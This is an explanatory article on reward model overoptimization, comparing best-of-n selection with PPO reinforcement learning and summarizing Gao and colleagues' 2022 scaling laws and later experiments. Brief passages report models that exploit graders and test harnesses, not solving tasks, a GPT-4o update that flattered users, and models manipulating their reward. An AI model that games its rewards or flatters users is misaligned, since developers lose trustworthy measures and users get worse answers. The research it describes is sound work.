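# How true quality changes when best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning optimizes the same proxy reward

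## Selecting outputs and training a model with the same imperfect reward

Overoptimization is the loss of true quality caused by optimizing an imperfect measure of quality too strongly. For language models, the measure is usually the score from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use this score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, they have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as the reward, which trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With either method, the answers often improve at first and then get worse while the score keeps rising. Both methods are exposed to the same reward model errors but optimize the score differently, so researchers have measured and modelled both to compare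 how they fail.

The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer tries to increase. The gold reward is the measure used as the truth in an experiment: human judgment, an exact check of the answer, or a larger reward model that stands in for people. A policy assigns a probability to every possible output, and the base policy is the language model before any optimization against the proxy reward.

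### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people which answers they prefer and fit a model to the choices, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

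The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 turns such pairs into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices that people actually made. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues put it at the average score of answers that the contractors had written themselves.

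A reward model trained on human preference labels can only be a proxy. The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time. A single number also represents preferences poorly because, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course, they change over time, depend on framing, have several dimensions and are sometimes circular.

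Errors are more serious for an optimizer when they consistently favor the same feature. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They then asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits and checked whether the reward model gave the edited version the higher score. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred the edited version (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 62.6% of the time and people 76.4%. A bias towards length has little effect on average accuracy, but selecting strongly for high scores will also select for length.

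### Best-of-n and PPO on one prompt

The InstructGPT paper includes the example prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy answers with a vague list 70% of the time, a specific and useful list 28% of the time, and a long, flattering, padded list 2% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, while their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy matches the gold reward on the two common answers but ranks the rare, worst answer highest.

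Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 4, the user gets the vague list only if all four draws are vague, which happens 24% of the time. In 8% of cases, at least one of the four is a padded list, and the user gets it because it has the highest proxy reward. In the remaining 68%, the user gets the specific list. The model's weights don't change. In a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI described the method as very simple and often competitive with reinforcement learning, with the drawback that the developer must generate and score n answers at every use.

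Reinforcement learning starts from a copy of the base policy and changes its weights. In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the current policy writes an answer to the prompt and the reward model scores the finished text. Another network, the value function, predicts that score. The update makes the answer's tokens (the word fragments that make up the text) more probable if the answer scored better than predicted, and less probable if it scored worse. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits each update so that the policy stays close to its recent version. The updated policy then writes the next batch of answers.

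That last step creates a feedback loop that best-of-n lacks. At the start, the padded list appears only once in fifty samples, but its score of 2 is far above the average of 0.32, so the update raises its probability. It then appears more often, and further updates raise its probability again. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the unchanged base policy. The two methods also differ in when they use compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, but after such training, the model generates only one answer per prompt and the reward model is no longer needed.

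### KL divergence and the tilted policy

To compare the two methods one needs a measure of how far each has moved from the base policy. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For every possible output y, take the natural logarithm of its new probability π(y) divided by its old probability π₀(y), then average with the new probabilities as weights:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

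KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and optimization shifts it to 90% "yes". Its divergence from the base policy is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats. If it always answers "yes", the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is larger if the favoured output was rarer. Making a one-in-a-hundred answer certain produces a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so moving far from the base policy requires enormous numbers of samples.

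Many developers build this measure into the training itself. KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

the average proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the distance from the base policy, where x is the prompt and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it holds the outputs near the sort of text on which the reward model had its training.

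This objective has an exact optimum, the tilted policy:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A large β leaves the policy almost where it was; as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability flows to the highest-scoring answer. In the career example with β = 0.5, the tilted policy gives the vague list 18%, the specific list 54% and the padded list 28%. A real PPO run may or may not reach these proportions.

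Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the tilted policy depends on their size. If the reward model scored the padded list at 1.1 instead of 2, best-of-n would return the same answers, but the padded list's share under the tilted policy with β = 0.5 would drop from 28% to 6%.

### Reading a Goodhart curve

A Goodhart curve plots gold reward against the amount of optimization of the proxy reward. For best-of-n in the career example, with the original scores, the points are these:

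| n | Padded list returned | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 28% | 1.27 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| 64 | 73% | 1.73 | −0.45 | 2.60 |

At first, selection mostly replaces vague lists with specific ones, and both proxy and gold reward rise. Gold reward peaks at 0.65 at about n = 6. Beyond that, extra samples mostly turn up padded lists, and proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. By n = 64 the user is worse off than with a single unselected answer. The main things to read from such a curve are how high the peak is, where it occurs and how steeply gold reward falls after it.

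The invented scores determine which method does better in this example. The best tilted policy reaches a gold reward of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for best-of-n. If the padded list scored 1.1, the best tilted policy would reach 0.78 and best-of-n would stay at 0.65.

Stiennon and colleagues plotted an early curve of this kind, using human judgment as the gold reward. They trained PPO policies with different KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually high scores corresponded to worse summaries. One heavily optimized policy, at a KL divergence of 250, summarized a post about taking up gymnastics with a text that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

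Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. Checking proxy reward on held-out data therefore does not reveal the problem, and outside the laboratory developers seldom have a gold curve to compare it with. Lambert's example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its reward signals. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though some expert testers felt that something was off. The model turned out to endorse almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

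The amount of optimization, on the horizontal axis, can be measured in three ways. The first is effort, meaning n for best-of-n and training steps for reinforcement learning. Effort is the natural measure for deciding when to stop, but samples and training steps have no common scale. The second is KL divergence, which gives both methods a common unit, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) against using it to compare methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing the proxy or true reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence. The third is the proxy reward itself, which allows the methods to be compared at equal gains in what they both optimize. Each reward model has its own scale, however, so this axis can't be shared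 by curves from experiments with different reward models.

Whether one method seems to "overoptimize faster" depends on what gold reward is plotted against, so any such claim should specify the axis. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence, reinforcement learning looked much slower than best-of-n, both at improving the answers and at making them worse. When they plotted it against proxy reward, the same runs looked much more alike.

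### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The curve is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he said that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities start using it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. The basketball examples below come from *New paper* (2018), a summary of Manheim and Garrabrant's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment.

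- Regressional Goodhart: selection on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man will probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
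- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes on the proxy, and the goal does not follow because the correlation between them did not run through the thing that changed. A person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The important division in overoptimization is between the regressional and extremal kinds. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of rational agents, compares this to the division between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that extremal failures are harder to foresee because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

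If answer length is only loosely related to quality, selecting for length partly selects for noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score. This is regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart: if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. In the simplest model, where the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, regressional Goodhart only flattens the gold-reward curve. A downturn must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal Goodhart.

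"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats causal Goodhart in reward models as related to regressional Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may reward length, and optimization then makes answers longer without making them more informative. The paper leaves aside adversarial Goodhart, in which the model actively manipulates the proxy, on the assumption that the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. That assumption is now dated, since Lambert describes current models that, under large-scale reinforcement learning on programming and agentic tasks, exploit the graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

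## The 2022 experiment that measured both curves

Tracing a Goodhart curve in detail with human judges is too expensive, because fitting a formula takes many points and each point needs many comparisons to distinguish neighbouring policies that differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of the human labelers. This let them score as many answers as they liked, for both best-of-n and PPO, and vary one factor at a time.

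### A reward model in place of the labelers

The gold reward came from the InstructGPT reward model, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the contractors' rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had used only this size because it saved compute and because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Gao's team used a policy to generate pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team dropped two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

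The higher-scoring answer was always labeled the better one, however small its lead, so the proxies' training labels had none of the disagreement that human labelers produce. The proxies' errors therefore came from their limited size and training data. The team also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier.

The base policy in most experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The team tested best-of-n with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit on each update slowed the policy's drift from the base policy. Afterwards they shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

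The paper includes the answers that best-of-n picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer picked | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
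| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy gave the right answer, a sponge, the highest score among ten samples, but among a thousand it scored a tornado highest. Gold reward then recovered, which shows how irregular the curve for a single prompt can be. The paper's smooth curves are averages over many prompts. In the last row, the gold model wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge, so the gold scores that the experiment uses to measure quality also contain errors.

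### One pool of answers for every n

Gao's team measured best-of-n with a method from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. The method needs fewer answers than running best-of-n directly. To measure best-of-1,000 directly, they would have had to generate 1,000 answers, look up the gold reward of the chosen one, and repeat with new answers until the average settled. Other values of n would have needed new answers too.

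The method draws one pool of N answers to a prompt and sorts them by proxy reward, from worst (rank 1) to best (rank N). Any n answers from the pool make up a valid best-of-n trial, so one can average over every possible group of n. There is no need to go through the groups one by one. The answer at rank i wins a group exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, and there are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing by the total number of groups gives each answer's weight:

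gold reward at n ≈ Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold(i), summed over ranks i from n to N.

In an invented pool of four answers, the gold rewards are 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, in rising order of proxy reward. For n = 1, all four count equally and the estimate is 0.40. For n = 2, best-of-n selects the top-ranked answer by proxy reward in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the lowest in none, so the estimate is (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/6 = 0.45. The estimate falls to 0.30 for n = 3 and 0.10 for n = 4, which gives a small Goodhart curve with its peak at n = 2.

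The estimate is unbiased because every group has the same expected result as a fresh trial, but it becomes less precise as n approaches N. At n = N only one group remains, and the estimate is the gold reward of the answer with the highest proxy reward. Estimates for n close to N therefore need to be averaged over many prompts to be precise.

### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The choice goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022), which reported that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. The paper's explanation is that nobody has yet tuned the base policy for reward, so a small change in its probabilities should change the reward in proportion, while the KL divergence grows with the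 square of the change. Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and each "yes" earns one point. Moving it to 60% "yes" raises the reward by 0.1 and produces a divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving it to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.082 nats.

With d on the horizontal axis, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

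- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and R is the gain over the base policy. The coefficients α and β differ by method and reward model. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which is usually written with the same letter. The bracketed term is the average gold reward gained per unit of distance. It falls linearly with d for best-of-n, but with the logarithm of d for reinforcement learning, which is much slower at large distances.

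The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and its height is β times that distance. The way down also differs. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL. Reinforcement learning loses it at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL.

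The paper gives the fitted coefficients only in plots, so this example uses invented values: α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL (nats) | n needed | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
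| 6 | 36 | 10¹⁶ | −2.40 | 0.85 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2 under best-of-n, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. It peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 under reinforcement learning, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where it reaches 0.90.

The exponential makes it hard to predict when to stop an RL training run, because a small error in a fitted coefficient can put the predicted peak far from the real one. If β falls by a tenth in both formulas, from 0.20 to 0.18, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to 4.9 nats, but the RL peak moves from 20 to 35 nats.

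### How well the formulas predict

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula because it correctly predicted later results. The team chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it held when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This extended the tested range less than the sample counts suggest, since sixty times as many samples raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

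In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues report that they chose the formula for reinforcement learning after seeing the entire data set. They then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and checked the resulting predictions against the rest. This tests the coefficients, but it isn't an independent test of the formula's form, because they had already seen the data it was supposed to predict when they chose it.

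The RL formula is also wrong near the starting point. As d approaches zero, −β log d grows without limit, so the curve leaves the origin with infinite slope. The team knew this and tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gave a finite slope but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ, which makes it behave almost like the logarithm. The team kept the logarithm to describe the middle and far parts of the curve.

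They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so it was harder to model than the true reward, even though the proxy is the one a developer can observe. The proxy reward looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly because they bend slightly. For both methods, the fits underestimated the proxy reward at high KL.

### Comparing best-of-n with PPO

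True quality rises and falls much more slowly against KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. Lambert reads the plots as showing that PPO uses about ten times as much KL, with a much sharper downturn for small reward models. The team calculated best-of-n's KL from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

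The two methods also differ in how far they can practically push optimization. In a companion post, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to get there. Best-of-n makes better use of a small KL budget, but it requires too much computation to be practical at large ones. The computation required often stops a developer before a best-of-n curve has fallen far, whereas a reinforcement learning run continues past its peak unless someone stops it.

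The two methods' curves look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, but they still differ in two ways. Early in training, PPO had to raise the proxy reward further than best-of-n to achieve the same gold reward, so a given proxy score indicated lower quality if it came from lightly trained PPO. Later, PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward, so a developer who could stop each method at its best point would have got better answers from PPO.

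The experiment compares best-of-n with PPO stopped at various points in training. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy at each point is a product of the training path rather than the tilted policy that solves a KL-regularized objective.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Larger proxies did better when the policy and the amount of data were fixed. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew, so the curves peaked later and higher. Because the coefficients change regularly, researchers can use measurements on small reward models to forecast the best gold reward that a larger one will allow.

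More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for an explicit law for data size in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao's team found that reward models of every size hardly improved on guessing below a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data barely helped. On a scale where guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not cross the threshold noticeably earlier, which contradicted some of OpenAI's internal findings and may be peculiar to this set-up.

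The team also asked whether held-out error alone determines how well a reward model withstands optimization, regardless of its size and training data. If so, a developer could compare reward models without running any optimization against them. The gold rewards at n = 1,000 gave weak evidence that held-out error alone is enough.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This surprised the researchers, since a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. One explanation the paper offers is that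 a larger policy is only a better model of the human demonstrations, and that optimization then reweights its answers in much the same way. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, the team added a KL penalty of varying strength, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy reward, as the penalty's formula implies, but no higher gold reward. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a certain distance from the base policy, and an unpenalized run stopped at the same distance had the same gold reward. In this experiment, the penalty was therefore equivalent to early stopping. The team left it out of all other runs because it also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

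A reader commenting on Leo Gao's forum summary pointed out that the proxy scores differed at equal KL, so training with and without the KL penalty must have produced different policies that the gold model happened to rate alike. The reader also argued that this equivalence should fail for a very good proxy, because a penalty that improves the proxy score at a given KL should then improve the gold score too. A member of the team had no firm answer but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something in those extra steps exploits the proxy further.

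The team was less confident in the finding that a KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from the base policy than in its other results. They had seen this finding recur in other environments, but had some evidence that it disappears with other hyperparameters. PPO itself makes the finding harder to interpret because it discourages large moves away from the policy's recent version, which slows the drift from the base policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the team did not know why. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to improve true quality at a given distance, but weak evidence that it usually fails to.

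### What α and β might measure

Gao and colleagues linked the coefficients to kinds of Goodhart's law. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and selection on noise alone would only make gold reward rise less steeply, so they took the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional loss. They attributed the β term, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart. β falls as proxy models grow, which fits this reading because one would expect larger reward models to be more robust on unfamiliar text.

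The division is not entirely clean. A commenter in the forum thread doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, and the person who replied conceded that only part of the regressional loss does and that "the rest is a bit blurry". The argument also relies on proxy reward being linear in d, which the team's own fits did not support. In the RL formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, because log 1 = 0. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would change α by an amount that depends on β, which makes α a doubtful measure of one kind of loss.

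The reading does lead to a prediction about retraining the reward model. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and before each stage trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh reward models would thus add βd log k and leave the α term unchanged, so they would reduce extremal loss but not regressional loss. With the invented RL coefficients above and d = 4.5, four stages would raise gold reward from 0.90 to about 2.1. The formula can't hold for large k, because its predicted reward grows without limit as the stages get shorter. The cause is the curve's infinite slope at the origin, which the team already considered wrong.

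A separate experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the general idea that fresh comparisons help, though it did not test the logarithm. They trained two policies, each with a different reward model. The reward models' data sets were equally large, but one contained only the original comparisons, while the other also included comparisons of answers from already optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

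### Limits of the synthetic set-up

The PPO results come from mostly default hyperparameters, and the paper warns that other settings might show different trends. This caveat matters most for the comparison with best-of-n, which has nothing to tune except n. The experiments used a single set of prompts, from InstructGPT, although the team saw similar-looking curves in the WebGPT setting.

The forum thread distinguishes three gaps: between the text a reward model trained on and the text it later scores, between the reward model and its data, and between the data and what people actually want. The third gap doesn't exist in this experiment because the synthetic labels are the truth by definition. In real use, labelers sometimes choose answers that only appear to meet their wishes, and optimization can exploit that too. Gao suggests in a summary that the third gap may contain most of the difficulty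 of specifying a good objective.

The published version adds that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Both are GPT-3 models, so they may share errors, and exploiting a shared error does not lower the gold score. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Larger proxies may therefore have done better partly because they copied the gold model more closely, including its errors, rather than because they judged answers more as people would.

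Gao and colleagues also advised caution in extrapolating the scaling laws, warning that the laws may break down, perhaps abruptly, once models can manipulate their reward model.

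## Later experiments in which a larger model stands in for the truth

Since 2022 several teams have rerun the experiment with open models and their own tasks, data and gold rewards, usually to test a remedy for overoptimization. Most saw gold reward rise and then fall. Few set out to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, so much of the evidence on that comparison comes from results collected for another purpose.

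### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the same 14 publicly available reward models for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They tested two base policies, language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on high-school mathematics. The gold rewards were the correctness of the answer and the score of the reward model that did best at picking one answer out of 64. None of the proxies was trained using the gold model, so their errors were those of reward models in actual use.

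The team ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, or 5.93 nats, and fitted the 2022 formula d(α − βd) to both the gold and the proxy curve. They then reduced each pair of curves to one number, γ, the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. For a hypothetical gold curve d(0.8 − 0.2d) and a straight proxy line 0.8d, from d = 0 to d = 2, the area between them is 0.53 and the area under the gold curve is 1.07, so γ is 0.5. A proxy that tracked the gold reward perfectly would have a γ of zero.

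Although γ came from best-of-n alone, it accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results across the reward models. A reward model that fails badly under best-of-n is therefore probably also a bad one to train against. This doesn't show whether the two Goodhart curves have the same shape, because the team compared γ with the accuracy of the trained policies, not with a gold curve during PPO training.

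*GRAM-R²* (2025) measures gold reward during PPO training. It proposes a reward model that reasons in text before judging an answer, and compares it with more conventional reward models. When the conventional models served as proxies, gold reward began to fall early in training while proxy reward kept rising. The paper describes this behaviour as similar to that under best-of-n, but the comparison concerns only the general pattern, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 2022 finding that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n.

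Gold reward doesn't always start to decline within the range of KL divergence that best-of-n can reach. *APLOT* (2025) introduces another way of training reward models and scores the selected answers with a gold model of 27 billion parameters. When a reward model trained this way served as the proxy, gold reward rose over the whole range of KL divergence tested.

### More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly

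Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in their coefficients as they added training data. Aouad and colleagues asked only how the height of the gold-reward peak depends on M, the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The base policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public website for comparing chatbots. The team paired these answers into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all.

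They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to 8 nats. If gold reward was still rising at that point, the recorded peak is too low.

Peak height rose almost linearly with √(ln M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. More data therefore raises the peak very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and by this fit, an equal further gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

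The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(ln M). The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels were exact. A theorem in the same paper predicts the square root, but ln M only doubles over this range of data, so the two curves are hard to distinguish. The number of prompts also grew with M, from two to 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

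Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with tilting instead of best-of-n. They reweighted each prompt's 8,192 answers by the tilted-policy formula and calculated the average gold reward under the new weights. In the noisy runs, they drew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap in gold reward, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The table gives the share of variation in peak height that √(ln M) explains.

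| Proxy parameters | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | exact | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The match between the last two columns shows that one formula describes both methods about equally well, not that both reach the same peak. Instead of training a policy, the team used tilting to reweight a fixed pool of answers from the base policy. This approximates the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning and is also the basis of soft best-of-n, a randomized form of selection. The experiment therefore compares best-of-n with an ideal form of reinforcement learning. It provides little evidence about PPO, because a fixed pool leaves out the feedback loop of a real PPO run and caps the KL divergence at ln 8,192,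 about 9 nats.

### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the optimizer combines. If the members make different mistakes, then when one overrates an answer, the others should not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with both methods in a set-up close to the 2022 one. The base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion and most of the proxies 44 million. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data, but in different orders and with different random starting weights in the final layer.

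The team tried three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four members give an answer 0.2 and the fifth gives it 3.0, while all five give a rival answer 0.6. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.76 to 0.60. The rival ranks higher by lowest score, 0.6 to 0.2, and by the variance-penalised mean with a coefficient of 0.5, 0.60 to 0.13. The last two rules are conservative, since one low score or a wide spread is enough to lower an answer's combined score substantially.

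Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), both conservative rules removed the downturn entirely. The mean also removed it when the labels were exact, but not when the team deliberately flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement among human labelers. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with exact labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The team used noisy labels when reproducing the 2022 best-of-n curves because overoptimization was otherwise hard to observe with a feasible number of samples.

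Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative ensembles reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01), they eliminated it without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop gold reward from declining, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

The team also matched final answers against those from single reward models and let the gold model pick the winner. These are the win rates for the variance penalty:

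| Proxy parameters | Labels | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | exact | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| 44 million | 25% flipped | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million | 25% flipped | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 25% flipped | 73.8% | 63.1% |

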